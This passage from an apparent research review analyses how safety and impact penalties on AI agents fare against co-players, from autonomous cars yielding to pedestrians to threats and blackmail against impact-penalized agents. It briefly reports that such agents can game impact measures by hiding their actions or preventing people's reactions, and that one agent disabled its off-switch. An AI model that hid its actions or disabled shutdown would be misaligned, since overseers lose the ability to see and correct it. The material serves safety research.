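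Those learners had no safety penalty, but we can see from their update rule what a penalty would do in Chicken. Each time the learner takes an action, its estimate of that action's value moves 5% of the way towards the payoff it received. Suppose it has learned that going is worth 1. At C = 10, four crashes in a row lower that estimate below −1, the lowest possible value of yielding. At C = 100, a single crash lowers it to −4.05. The learner updates its estimates only for actions it takes, and it almost never tries one that looks much worse, so it may keep yielding long after the co-player has become willing to yield too.

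Steering can also benefit the learners. Arslantas and colleagues found that when the strategist and two learners had the same goals, all three did better than three ordinary learners, averaging 0.240 instead of 0.159.

### The crosswalk model

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the urban planning researcher Millard-Ball applied the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk without a traffic signal. Each can go or yield. If the pedestrian goes and the car yields, the pedestrian avoids a wait or a detour. If both go, the pedestrian may be injured or killed. The car loses time by yielding and risks a collision by going. US law gives the pedestrian priority, but UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* notes that the police hardly ever enforce it, so behaviour depends on local custom as much as on law.

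Millard-Ball first solved the game with a human driver. The pedestrian yields because they have far more to lose and can't know whether the driver is drunk or distracted. When a self-driving car replaces the human driver, the pedestrian crosses and the car stops. A collision would be equally bad for the pedestrian in both cases, but the self-driving car is less likely to keep going. If being hit is a million times as bad as giving way, crossing makes sense only when the chance that the car keeps going is below one in a million, and a pedestrian can't be that sure that an unfamiliar human driver will stop.

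The prediction assumes that the car obeys the law and has enough room to brake, and that the pedestrian knows it will stop. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball also points out that people have to be able to tell which cars drive themselves. The cars would also have to be extremely reliable. By the 1/C rule, a one in 100,000 chance that the sensors miss a pedestrian would keep this pedestrian on the kerb. Real people may not weigh such small risks so carefully.

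If the assumptions hold, Millard-Ball expects people to cross wherever they like and cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane. Self-driving cars might also cut in front of each other, because the other car will brake. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* sets out his three possible futures. In one, pedestrians take over city centres and cars drop their passengers at the edge. In another, governments restrain pedestrians with fences and fines. In the third, people keep driving, because a human driver might still win at Chicken. Robotaxis have since made it possible to check the prediction in real traffic.

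A designer might not mind the cars giving way to pedestrians, as with the warehouse worker in a hurry, and a city might be happy to accept slower cars in return for streets where children can play. The same weakness would be harder to defend if robbers were stepping into the road.

### Giving the agent different preferences

An owner can sometimes gain by hiring an agent whose goals differ from the owner's. Fershtman and Judd showed this in 1987 for firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. If an owner visibly rewards a manager for sales as well as profit, the manager produces more and the rival produces less. Suppose two identical firms face linear demand, and each owner earns 100 when both managers maximize profit. If only one owner adds a sales incentive and sets it optimally, that owner earns 112.5 and the rival earns 56. If both do this, each earns 72.

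In Chicken, an owner could build an agent that acts as if it loses only 0.5 in a crash. This agent would go whatever the other player did, and penalized agents would yield to it. But if a second owner did the same, the two agents would crash every time they met, and each owner would lose the full 10 points. A safety penalty is the same kind of delegation in the opposite direction, because an owner who loses 10 in a crash builds an agent that acts as if it loses 100. Competition therefore pressures owners to lower λ, and other road users bear part of the loss.

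The result depends on the type of competition. When firms with similar products compete on price, Fershtman and Judd found that owners do better with less aggressive managers, because one firm's higher price encourages its rival to charge more too. In markets like that, a penalty that made an agent less aggressive might raise its owner's profits, at its customers' expense.

### Firmness with a small chance of collision

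Another reply is to keep the agent mostly careful but have it sometimes refuse to yield. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models two road users who approach a crossing and choose a slow or fast speed at each step. The paper solves the game backwards from the crossing point and finds that, when the players can signal only through their positions, the best strategies for both include a non-zero chance of collision.

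The size of this chance depends on how much harm the collision would do. To deter a co-player who would lose C points in a collision, the agent must go with a probability above 1/C, so that the average harm it threatens exceeds the 1 point at stake. A car would have to go more than half the time if it could only give people a fright worth 2 points, but only slightly more than once in a million meetings if it could do a million points of harm. Even at that lower rate, if ten million people a year tested a fleet of such cars, the cars would hit about ten of them.

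Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, consider deliberate collisions unethical and warn that the law might treat a death caused this way as murder. They prefer milder, more frequent penalties, such as driving uncomfortably close to people who push in front of the vehicle, and also discuss horns and jets of water. Even these penalties would be unusual, since engineers hardly ever design civilian machines to make members of the public worse off on purpose.

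Their analysis also suggests that a car's firmness could depend on its distance from the pedestrian. When the car is far enough away, the pedestrian can still get out of its path without the car's help. Closer in, only the car can prevent a collision. The car could hold its speed in the outer zone and always brake in the inner one. This would reduce safety only slightly, but a determined pedestrian could still win by stepping straight into the inner zone, as Schelling's pedestrians did with the trucks.

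Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested randomized firmness on a real vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times while it chose between full and half speed using the game's solution. Pedestrians won 57% of the 572 recorded moments of conflict, and the vehicle won the rest. The pedestrians behaved as though a collision would be only as bad as a delay of about three seconds. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could stop it, which was necessary three times when participants deliberately tested the safeguard. The experiment shows that such a controller can work, but it did not include an always-yielding vehicle for comparison, and the three-second figure can't be used to predict how people would treat a car at normal speed.

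Accounts of this model differ on what happens when one side has more to lose. Camara and Fox report that the weaker player yields more often. Soni and Fox write that the stronger player yields less often while the weaker one's behaviour stays the same. In the random equilibrium of the one-shot game, the stronger player yields more often when a collision becomes worse for the weaker player. Designers can't yet rely on the model to predict how a larger λ would affect a car's chances.

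### Hiding the penalty weight

A designer could also make penalized agents look like the others, so that the risk of meeting a reckless one deters exploitation, as in the aisle. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) analyses a junction where a cyclist randomly meets either a human driver, who may be distracted, or an autonomous vehicle programmed to be as risk-averse as possible.

On a road, this protection could last a long time. Suppose human drivers fail to yield in 10% of meetings, self-driving cars always yield, and pedestrians have a collision cost of 1,000. If pedestrians can't tell the cars apart, they should start stepping out only when more than 99% of the cars are self-driving. But the protection would disappear as the roads became safer, and until then people would wait for cars that were going to stop anyway. Someone who mistook an unmarked human-driven car for a self-driving one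 could also step out in front of a driver who doesn't yield.

### Fines, fences and liability

Outside enforcement reduces what the co-player gains by pushing in, so the agent doesn't have to threaten anyone. If pushing in brings a fine with probability r, and r times the fine is more than 1 point, the co-player prefers to yield even to an agent that always yields. When the police catch one offender in a hundred, the fine must exceed 100 points. Cameras on the cars could catch more people. Camara and Fox mention reports that the Chinese city of Shenzhen has tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers.

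Millard-Ball also considers removing crosswalks and fencing off the road. Scientific American adds that the law could make pedestrians who break the rules liable for most collisions. These measures would let designers keep a high λ, so they reduce safety less than threatening collisions does. They still reduce it somewhat, because people who cross despite a fence do so where drivers don't expect them, and a manufacturer that no longer pays for collisions has less reason to prevent them. Pedestrians would also lose much of the freedom that careful cars could have given them.

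## Theory and simulation: who does the work when one partner is cautious

Fines and fences help against a co-player that wants the agent out of its way. A co-player that shares a job with the agent, here called a partner, usually wants the agent to do more of the work. Economists model such jobs as public goods games. All the players receive the same shared reward R, which depends on what everyone does, and each pays for its own effort:

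payoff to player i = R(a₁, …, a_N) − cᵢ(aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is player i's action and cᵢ(aᵢ) is what that action costs the player.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* gives an example with two robots that push an object towards a target one unit away. If they push with efforts a₁ and a₂, robot i loses

½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² + ½aᵢ²

The first term is the shared loss when the object misses the target, and the second is the loss from the robot's own effort. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each robot minimizes its loss by pushing until its effort equals the remaining shortfall, 1 − a₁ − a₂. The two efforts and the shortfall add to 1, so each is 1/3, and each robot loses ½ × 1/9 + ½ × 1/9 = 0.111.

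Both robots would do better if each pushed with an effort of 0.4, which would reduce each one's loss to 0.100, the lowest equal loss they can reach. They stop at 1/3 because neither takes account of how its effort benefits the other. If either robot does more, the other does less, by half of the increase.

### Preparing for a partner's failure

A strategically risk-averse agent values an action by imagining that its partner behaves worse than expected:

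cautious value = minimum over p of [ average payoff if the partner plays p + (1/τ) × KL(p, x) ]

Here x is the partner's actual mix of actions and p is any other mix. KL(p, x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two are and is zero if they are the same. The formula works like an adversary that can change the partner's behaviour to hurt the agent but is penalised for every departure from x. If τ is close to 0, the penalty is so large that the agent considers only the average outcome under x. If τ is very large, the agent prepares for the worst its partner could do.

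The paper's second example is a game in which two players each choose to collaborate, at a cost of 0.4, or to defect for free. Both get 1 if at least one of them collaborates. Suppose the partner collaborates 90% of the time. Collaborating is worth 0.6 for certain and defecting is worth 0.9 on average, so a risk-neutral player defects. At τ = 5, defecting is worth only

−(1/5) × ln(0.9 × e^(−5) + 0.1) = 0.45

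and the player collaborates. The switch happens at a τ of about 3.4. This is the same certainty equivalent that Dhoot and colleagues used for money gambles, but here it applies only to uncertainty about the partner.

*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) introduced the equilibrium that goes with this definition. Its players are cautious about each other and make mistakes, so they choose better actions more often but not every time. They are not averse to their own randomness, because an equilibrium might not exist if they were. If the players are cautious enough and random enough, a computer can find such an equilibrium efficiently in any game with finitely many actions, whereas Nash equilibria can be intractable even with two players. The model can also reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within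 1%, but the researchers fitted its settings to each game, so this is only mild evidence that human partners are cautious in the same way.

### One cautious robot or two

The robots' efforts vary randomly around their averages, and a number ε sets how much. The figures below use the averages and leave out the losses this variation causes.

Suppose τε/2 = 1/2. The imagined adversary lowers the partner's effort until the shortfall is twice the real one. This quadruples the shared loss, but the adversary's own cost offsets half of the quadrupled loss, so the cautious robot gives the shared loss double weight. It therefore raises its effort to twice the real shortfall. If both robots are cautious, the shortfall is 0.2 and each contributes 0.4. If only one is cautious, the shortfall is 0.25, the cautious robot contributes 0.5, and its partner contributes 0.25.

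| | Cautious robot's effort | Partner's effort | Cautious robot's loss | Partner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cautious | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Both cautious | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Only one cautious | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.0625 |

(In the first two rows the robots are interchangeable. The paper works out only the symmetric cases. The last row comes from putting different values of τ into its general formula.)

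Two cautious robots reach exactly the efforts that are best for the pair. More generally, the paper proves that the expected shared reward rises if any player becomes more risk-averse in games like this one, where the shared reward depends on total effort and both rewards and costs are quadratic. In the table, total effort rises from 0.67 when neither robot is cautious to 0.75 when one is and 0.80 when both are.

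This is a "free lunch" in the theorem's terms, but the shared reward subtracts nothing for effort. When two robots are equally cautious, each one's losses start to rise again once τε/2 passes 1/2, and above 6/7 each is worse off than with no caution.

The theorem also does not determine how the loss is divided between the robots. When only one robot is cautious, the combined loss hardly changes (0.219 instead of 0.222), but most of it falls on the cautious robot. If the partner had kept its effort at 1/3, the cautious robot would have lost 0.123. Its own caution therefore adds 0.012 to its loss, and the partner exploits that caution by doing less, which adds another 0.033.

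If the robots have different owners, each owner does better with a risk-neutral robot whatever the other chooses. The owner loses 0.111 instead of 0.156 when the partner robot is risk-neutral, and 0.0625 instead of 0.100 when it is cautious. Yet each owner loses less when both robots are cautious (0.100) than when both are risk-neutral (0.111), so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that owns both robots can avoid this by making both cautious.

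An unreliable partner gets even more work out of a cautious robot. The cautious robot counts the shared loss 1/(1 − τε/2) times, where ε is the partner's noise. At τ = 1, raising the partner's ε from 1 to 1.5 raises this multiplier from 2 to 4, and the cautious robot then does 0.67 while its partner does 0.17. Erratic pushing also has a downside for the partner, but the effort it saves outweighs this if the target is more than about 2.7 units away. With a perfectly predictable partner, the multiplier is 1 and the robot behaves as if it were risk-neutral.

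### A penalty on the agent's own effort

An impact penalty can have the opposite effect. Suppose a penalty for moving things doubles one robot's effort cost. That robot now pushes only until its effort is half the shortfall, shifting work to its partner. It does 0.2 and its partner does 0.4. Not counting the penalty, the penalized robot's loss falls from 0.111 to 0.100, while its partner's rises to 0.160.

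As in bargaining, the result depends on what the designer penalizes. If the designer instead penalized the robot for leaving the object short of the target, and this made the robot give the shortfall double weight, the robot would contribute 0.5 and its partner 0.25, exactly as if the robot were strategically risk-averse.

The penalty on effort even gives the robot the best result it could get by committing first. If the robot committed to an effort a₁, its partner would respond with half of what remained, and the robot would lose

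⅛(1 − a₁)² + ½a₁²

This is smallest at a₁ = 0.2, so an owner who wanted to get the most work from the partner, relative to the robot's own effort and the shared result, would choose this penalty. The penalty works only if the partner adapts. If the partner kept its effort at 1/3, the penalized robot would lose 0.123.

The owners' incentives are now reversed. Each gains by penalizing its own robot's effort, whatever the other owner does, but if both do it, each robot's effort is 0.25 and each loses 0.156. Competition could therefore lead owners to penalize effort, which leaves everyone worse off, and to reject caution about partners even though it would benefit everyone. If the partner is a person, such as a warehouse worker, the penalty on effort might look safe in the robot's records even though the worker is pushing a fifth more than before.

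### Countries that cut emissions first

Countries that cut emissions have the same problem as the robots, since every country benefits from the total cut but pays for its own. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens if one country cuts more than its economic interest requires, perhaps because its people care about a cleaner world. The others respond by cutting less, because the leader's effort makes further cuts less valuable to them. Their response cancels only part of the extra cut, so total emissions still fall (Brandt 2003, *Unilateral actions*).

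Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, used a version with five countries. The leader's emissions cut rises from 30 units to 40, and each of the other four reduces its cut from 47 to 46. The total rises from 218 to 224, so the followers cancel 4 of the 10 extra units. If we leave out the special value that the leader puts on cuts, its profit falls by about 1,030 in the game's currency and each follower's rises by about 1,950, so the group's total profit rises.

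A leader that cared only about its own profit would use the first move to cut 18 units instead of 30, because the followers would then cut slightly more. The penalty on effort gives a robot the same advantage.

Sturm and Weimann also ran the game with 120 economics students, in groups of five that played ten rounds. When one student in each group moved first, this leader usually began close to the level that was best for the whole group. A few followers cooperated, but most exploited the leader's effort.

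Leading can backfire more seriously if negotiations follow. Hoel found that an early cut weakens the leader's bargaining position and can leave total emissions higher than if the leader had waited. In Nash's terms, the other countries have a better disagreement point because they benefit from the leader's cut even without a deal. A cautious agent could weaken its position in the same way by doing extra work before agreeing on how to divide it.

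Brandt describes a case in which going first does help. If cutting emissions costs about the same in every country and only one country knows that the cost is low, it can persuade the others of this by making a large early cut, and they then cut more too. But the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the strongest response, so the response will tend to be weaker than it expected.

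### Enough caution to stop free-riding

In the robot example, two equally cautious robots share the work equally, but so do two risk-neutral ones. Other games have equilibria in which one of two identical players does most of the work. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* measures free-riding in an equilibrium by δ, the difference between the two players' average effort costs. It proves that in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, no equilibrium has free-riding above δ once both players' risk aversion satisfies

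τ > C/δ²

where C depends on the rewards, the costs and the noise. The proof uses the fact that a very cautious player makes little use of its forecast of the partner and prepares for the worst case. Both players face the same worst case, which has only one best response, so they end up acting almost alike.

In the collaborate-or-defect game with noise of ε = 0.2, risk-neutral players have one equilibrium in which both collaborate about 56% of the time and two in which one player collaborates about 88% of the time and the other about 20%. Solving the equations for higher values of τ shows that the unequal equilibria disappear at about τ = 0.8. The theorem's formula, however, guarantees a gap below 0.2 only when τ is above 300, so designers would have to find a suitable level of caution by experiment.

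The result depends on both players being cautious. If one is extremely cautious and the other is risk-neutral, the cautious player assumes that its partner will defect, so it collaborates 95% of the time, and the partner then collaborates only 15% of the time. The free-riding continues, with the cautious player now doing most of the work. Its average payoff is 0.58, the same as in the equal equilibrium without caution, while its partner's rises from 0.58 to 0.90.

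Equal effort doesn't guarantee that the job gets done either. Suppose the players get the reward only if both collaborate. With the same costs and noise, risk-neutral players each collaborate about 94% of the time. When both players are extremely cautious, each expects the other to let them down, so each collaborates only 12% of the time and they finish the job about once in 70 attempts. Neither free-rides on the other, so the theorem still holds.

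### Training agents to be cautious

The paper turns its definition into a training method called SRPO (strategically risk-averse policy optimization) and compares it with IPPO (independent proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method in which all agents learn at the same time. SRPO trains each agent with an adversary in the partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but receives a penalty for behaving very differently from the real partner. Training takes about twice as long, although agents that share one policy can avoid most of the extra time.

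The clearest test of free-riding was a simulated kitchen on a five-by-five grid. Two agents shared 1 point for each onion they picked up and 10 for each onion they put in the pot, but each agent lost 0.2 points for every move it made and 2 for a collision. In all 30 training runs with IPPO, one agent learned to avoid moving while the other did the work. When two agents that had learned to avoid moving were paired, they earned little. Agents trained with SRPO both contributed, earned more, and kept earning about as much with partners from other training runs. In further runs, free-riding disappeared as τ increased.

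The other simulations mostly tested how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. In a game of tag, SRPO's chasers did slightly worse than IPPO's in training but much better with new partners or a new runner. In a warehouse simulation, both methods trained robots in teams of four and did equally well at that size. IPPO's deliveries fell quickly in larger teams because its robots collided more often, and SRPO's robots did much better than IPPO's in teams of ten.

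The language-model test used school mathematics problems. Two models answered separately, then saw each other's reasoning and revised their answers over two more rounds. The researchers paired Qwen models of different sizes and counted a problem as solved only if both finished with the right answer. SRPO did better in all six pairings. The largest gain was from 71.0% to 84.8%, and the other five ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. When the partner was a small Llama model without this training, the Qwen models' own accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points. SRPO's models were harder to mislead and better at correcting a partner's mistake. But each model had only one training run with each method, and accuracy doesn't measure how two models divide the work.

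The partners in these tests didn't keep learning, so they couldn't adapt to a cautious agent. The results show that caution protects an agent from partners that behave in unfamiliar ways, including some that already free-ride. But the tests didn't include a partner that discovers the agent's caution and does less in response, which is the case in the one-sided calculations.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with another algorithm. Its agents performed competitively with familiar partners and coped better with unfamiliar ones than agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium. The paper also distinguishes between risk from other agents and risk from the environment. A designer could use this distinction to make a robot careful about a slippery floor without also making it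 do the work of an unreliable partner.

### Avoiding variance

In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022) instead define a cautious agent as one that values a strategy at its average payoff minus γ times the variance caused by the other players' choices. Every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium between such agents.

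In the main example, two cars are stuck behind slow tractors on a two-way road. If both stay in their lanes, each gets 5. If one overtakes, it gets 20 and the other gets 0. If both overtake, each gets −50. Suppose the other car overtakes 1% of the time. Overtaking then yields 19.3 on average with a variance of 48.5, while staying yields 4.95 with a variance of 0.25. A car whose safety penalty is γ times the variance stays in its lane if γ is above about 0.3.

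Two such cars can both stay in their lanes and get 5 each. But if only one is cautious, the other can overtake every time and get 20 while the cautious car gets nothing, as in the game of Chicken. The variance penalty doesn't discourage this outcome, because a car that always overtakes is perfectly predictable and causes no variance. The formula also penalizes good surprises as much as bad ones, which Slumbers and colleagues list as a limitation.

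They then trained agents in a driving simulator. Over 50 drives, pairs of cautious cars crashed 5.5 times on average, while pairs from five other training methods crashed between 38.5 and 43 times. The cautious cars waited for the oncoming lane to clear before they overtook. Their average reward was also higher, at 4.36 against 1.60 for the best of the other methods. But both cars in every pair were cautious, so neither had to deal with a driver that overtook without waiting.

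In a second simulation, Slumbers and colleagues mixed the two kinds of agent. Each agent could hunt a stag, which was safe only if both hunted together, or gather plants alone. Pairs trained with the other methods caught between 26 and 29 stags on average, while cautious pairs caught about 0.5 and gathered 20 plants. The cautious pairs were not clearly safer, since the stag gored them 5.7 times, compared with 2.8 to 6.8 times for the others. When a cautious agent was paired with one trained towards a Nash equilibrium, the cautious agent gathered plants safely while its partner kept hunting alone and the stag gored it repeatedly. The caution hurt the partner most here, because the cautious agent protected itself by leaving the joint task instead of doing more of it.

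## Formal analysis: impact penalties when other agents react

The cautious hunters avoided the joint task because their objective penalized uncertainty about a partner. An impact penalty instead compares the world, or what the agent can achieve in it, with a baseline, and has no separate term for partners. Other people and machines also change the world. Whether their changes count against the agent, and what a co-player can gain by threatening to make them, both depend on the baseline.

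### Whose changes count

Suppose an agent carries parcels through a shared yard. Some people would rearrange things there anyway, and others do so in response to the agent. The baselines treat these changes differently:

| Baseline | Changes others would make anyway | Reactions to the action the agent is considering | Reactions to something the agent did earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Count | Count | Count |
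| Inaction since the start | Don't count | Count | Count |
| Stepwise inaction | Don't count | Count, if the agent looks ahead | Don't count |

The agent has a reason to prevent any change that the penalty counts. If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, the agent can ignore people's routine work, which would have happened anyway. But after it delivers a parcel, it benefits from stopping people from doing anything new in response. A stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. People will react to the delivered parcel even if the agent does nothing more, so stopping them would count as a deviation.

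*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) measures an AI's impact against a baseline in which nobody ever switched it on, so even reactions to the AI's existence count as impact. People might report and discuss the fact that the AI had done something, and this could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. In that case no penalty weight would work, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact. The paper's partial remedy is a sealed box that hides whether the AI is running, so that people can react only to what it does.

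### Interference

An agent interferes when it stops changes for reasons unrelated to its task. In the sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0 for taking the dish off the belt to 1 for leaving it alone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since both routes to the goal were equally quick and it usually took the harmless one. With a starting-state baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0, which was worse than having no penalty. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty.

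The third deviation measure, unreachability, depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It didn't cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because nothing the agent did could bring back the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices. A co-player who wanted a reckless agent could deliberately cause this by making one irreversible change at the start.

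In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested a starting-state baseline in a more complicated world. SafeLife is a grid based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells come alive or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. In one task, the agent had to remove unwanted red patterns. Some levels also contained spawners, which keep creating yellow patterns at random. The agent lost λ points for each cell that differed from its starting state and got them back if it restored the cell.

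| λ | Performance without spawners | Performance with spawners | Disruption of the yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

(All figures are fractions of the maximum possible. Random variation alone produces a disruption of about 0.1.)

The unpenalized agent hardly disturbed the yellow patterns. With the penalty at λ = 0.5, the agent destroyed almost all of them, because each new pattern moved the world further from its starting state. It took an average of 988 steps per level, up from 131. Damage to the fragile green patterns, which a careful agent should leave alone, fell only from 0.28 to 0.23. The effect depends on the task, since in levels where the agent had to build patterns instead of removing them, disruption of the yellow patterns didn't rise until λ reached 1.5.

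The spawners also reduced the penalized agent's performance, from 0.70 to 0.29 at λ = 1, but made no difference to the unpenalized agent's. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the spawners caused large, seemingly random penalties early in each level, which drowned out the reward for the task. A spawner has no aims, but a person who keeps making things would have the same effect on this penalty, so a co-player might only need to keep changing things to stop such an agent from working.

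### A definition, and a partial proof

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally defined interference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when its only reward is the term that discourages side effects, it can score more than it would by following its default behaviour, such as standing still.

Their own side-effects term is a bonus for staying able to do tasks that the designer might set next. They show with a two-state example how easily such a bonus leads to interference. Applied to the restaurant, suppose the next task needs the dish intact with probability F₀ and needs it eaten with probability F₁. While the dish is intact, the agent could still do either task. Once the customer eats it, only one remains possible. The agent gains by saving the dish if

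F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless the next task is at least a hundred times as likely to need the dish eaten as to need it intact.

The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has done nothing since the start, and to give no credit for tasks that the copy couldn't do. The copy can't use a dish that the customer has eaten, so the agent earns nothing by saving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in any deterministic environment. In the sushi test, agents without the comparison interfered once per episode and agents with it never did. When a neural network estimated the bonus, agents interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the comparison and 0.05 times with it.

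But the proof covers only an agent with no task. Once the agent starts work, its world differs from the copy's, and people react to the difference. If a reaction makes a future task impossible for the agent but not for the copy, the agent loses some of its bonus, so it can still gain by preventing the reaction.

### Clinginess and scapegoating

In 2018 Turner argued that impact penalties face a more general dilemma. An agent can cause a forest fire by lighting it, by persuading someone else to light it, or by doing something innocent that eventually leads someone else to light it. If the agent could predict everything, the fire would follow from its choice in all three cases. If it is penalized for all three, the result is clinginess, because other people's choices can then add to its penalty.

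The alternative is to penalize the agent only for its own effects. Turner imagines an agent that pushes a vase to where a person can reach it, and the person then decides to break it. The vase would be intact if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized under an ordinary inaction baseline. Turner worked out a step-by-step comparison that leaves out the person's decision. This removes the clinginess but allows scapegoating, because the agent can now avoid the penalty by threatening or coercing someone into breaking the vase. An agent could also act through other agents it has built.

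Turner saw no simple way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who just decides to break it. He came to doubt that any rule could do so without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. He argued from thought experiments about an agent that predicts other people perfectly, and he allowed that someone might find a better rule.

### What later measures fixed

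Later in 2018 Turner proposed attainable utility preservation as a solution, and it passed the sushi test. Its penalty doesn't depend on who does the damage. If the agent forces someone to break the vase, it becomes less able to pursue goals that involve the vase, just as if it had broken the vase itself. It therefore gets the same penalty and gains nothing by scapegoating, provided it foresees the result. And because the baseline is stepwise, the agent has no reason to stop people from reacting to what it has already done.

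Clinginess remains in another form. Before it acts, the agent compares futures that include people's reactions, so it prefers actions that people will hardly react to. This is often good, because it discourages the agent from upsetting people. But the agent can also gain by making sure in advance that people can't react, or by hiding what it does. Turner listed both among the ways to game the measure. He suggested an extra penalty for any action that doesn't advance the task, and expected it to work, but didn't prove it.

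The stepwise baseline also has a drawback, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. If the agent leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't undo the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. Similarly, if the threat to the vase were a person the agent had provoked rather than the wind, the agent would have no reason to calm that person down.

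Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend measuring inaction from the start, but that restores the incentive to restrain people who react to the agent's work. Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers need a new baseline, because the existing ones either allow both useful and harmful undoing or prevent both. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise version because it penalizes each effect only once and never penalizes inaction.

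### Threatening a penalized agent

Work on impact penalties is mostly about what the agent might do to other people. Participants in online discussions of Turner's measure considered whether the agent might extort people, but only briefly mentioned that the agent might be blackmailed. A small example shows what a co-player could do to the agent.

Suppose the agent's task is worth 1, and it has a single auxiliary goal worth 10 if it does nothing. The penalty weight is 0.5, and there is no scaling term. A co-player announces that if the agent does the task, it will cut the value of the auxiliary goal to 6, perhaps by blocking a road that the agent would need. The agent predicts this reaction and believes the threat. Doing the task then scores

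1 − 0.5 × |6 − 10| = −1

Staying idle scores 0, so the agent stays idle and the co-player never has to block the road. The threat would work as long as the agent believed it would cause a cut of more than 2. In general, the cut must exceed the task's value divided by λ, so a heavier penalty makes smaller threats work.

The co-player can also offer to leave the road open if the agent does it a favour along with the task. Accepting is better for the agent than staying idle as long as it loses less than 1 by doing the favour, so the co-player can take almost all of the task's value.

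Now suppose the co-player wants the agent to act, and threatens to block the road if it stays idle. A stepwise inaction baseline assumes the agent does nothing, so the road is blocked there too and staying idle carries no penalty. The co-player therefore can't use the penalty to force the agent to act, although it could still do so by threatening the task reward itself. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the threat discourages the agent from acting. Obeying would keep the auxiliary value at 10 while the baseline is 6, and this difference of 4 adds a penalty of 2 points. An agent that was about to do the task instead stays idle, and the co-player blocks the road.

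With a starting-state baseline, the threat does force the agent to act. The baseline value remains 10, so the agent receives a penalty of 2 if it stays idle while the co-player blocks the road. To avoid this, it will do any job that lowers its score by less than 2, even one that is useless to its designer. In Krakovna and colleagues' formula, the penalty applies at every time step, so if the road would stay blocked for ten steps, the agent will do any job that lowers its score by less than 20.

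Older versions of the inaction baseline are also vulnerable. Armstrong and Levinstein compare against a world in which the AI was never switched on. Nobody threatens the AI in that world, so the road stays open. If the penalty measured the same auxiliary value against that world, the threat would again expose the agent to a penalty of 2. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, the result depends on whether the co-player would have threatened an agent that had never acted. If the agent's earlier work prompted the threat, the baseline contains no threat, and the co-player can again force the agent to act.

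Some penalties apply only to gains in auxiliary value, to discourage the agent from acquiring power. With such a penalty, the agent is unaffected by a threat to block the road if it works. But the co-player could promise to raise the auxiliary value to 14 if the agent does the task, perhaps by giving the agent control of a second warehouse. That increase would take 2 points off the agent's score, so the agent stays idle.

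The table gives the agent's score for doing the task, then its score for staying idle:

| Penalty | Cut to 6 if it works | Cut to 6 if it stays idle | Rise to 14 if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, all changes | −1, 0: stays idle | −1, 0: stays idle | −1, 0: stays idle |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | −1, 0: stays idle | 1, 0: works | 1, 0: works |
| Stepwise inaction, gains only | 1, 0: works | −1, 0: stays idle | −1, 0: stays idle |
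| Starting state, all changes | −1, 0: stays idle | 1, −2: works | −1, 0: stays idle |

A losses-only penalty gives the co-player the fewest ways to stop the agent. But Turner's losses-only agent was also the one that disabled its off-switch, so a designer can't simply choose that version.

### The scaling term

Turner's full formula divides the penalty by the auxiliary value in the do-nothing world. The agent can't lose more than that whole value, so the penalty for a loss never exceeds λ. At λ = 0.5, the agent will therefore still do a task worth 1, however large a cut to the auxiliary value another agent threatens in response.

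Gifts have no such limit, but they have to be larger than before, because the co-player would have to raise the value above 30 to stop the agent. A threat to cut the value if the agent stays idle becomes more dangerous, because it shrinks the number the penalty is divided by. Cutting the do-nothing value below about 3.3 is enough to stop the agent, and the penalty for working grows without limit as that value approaches zero.

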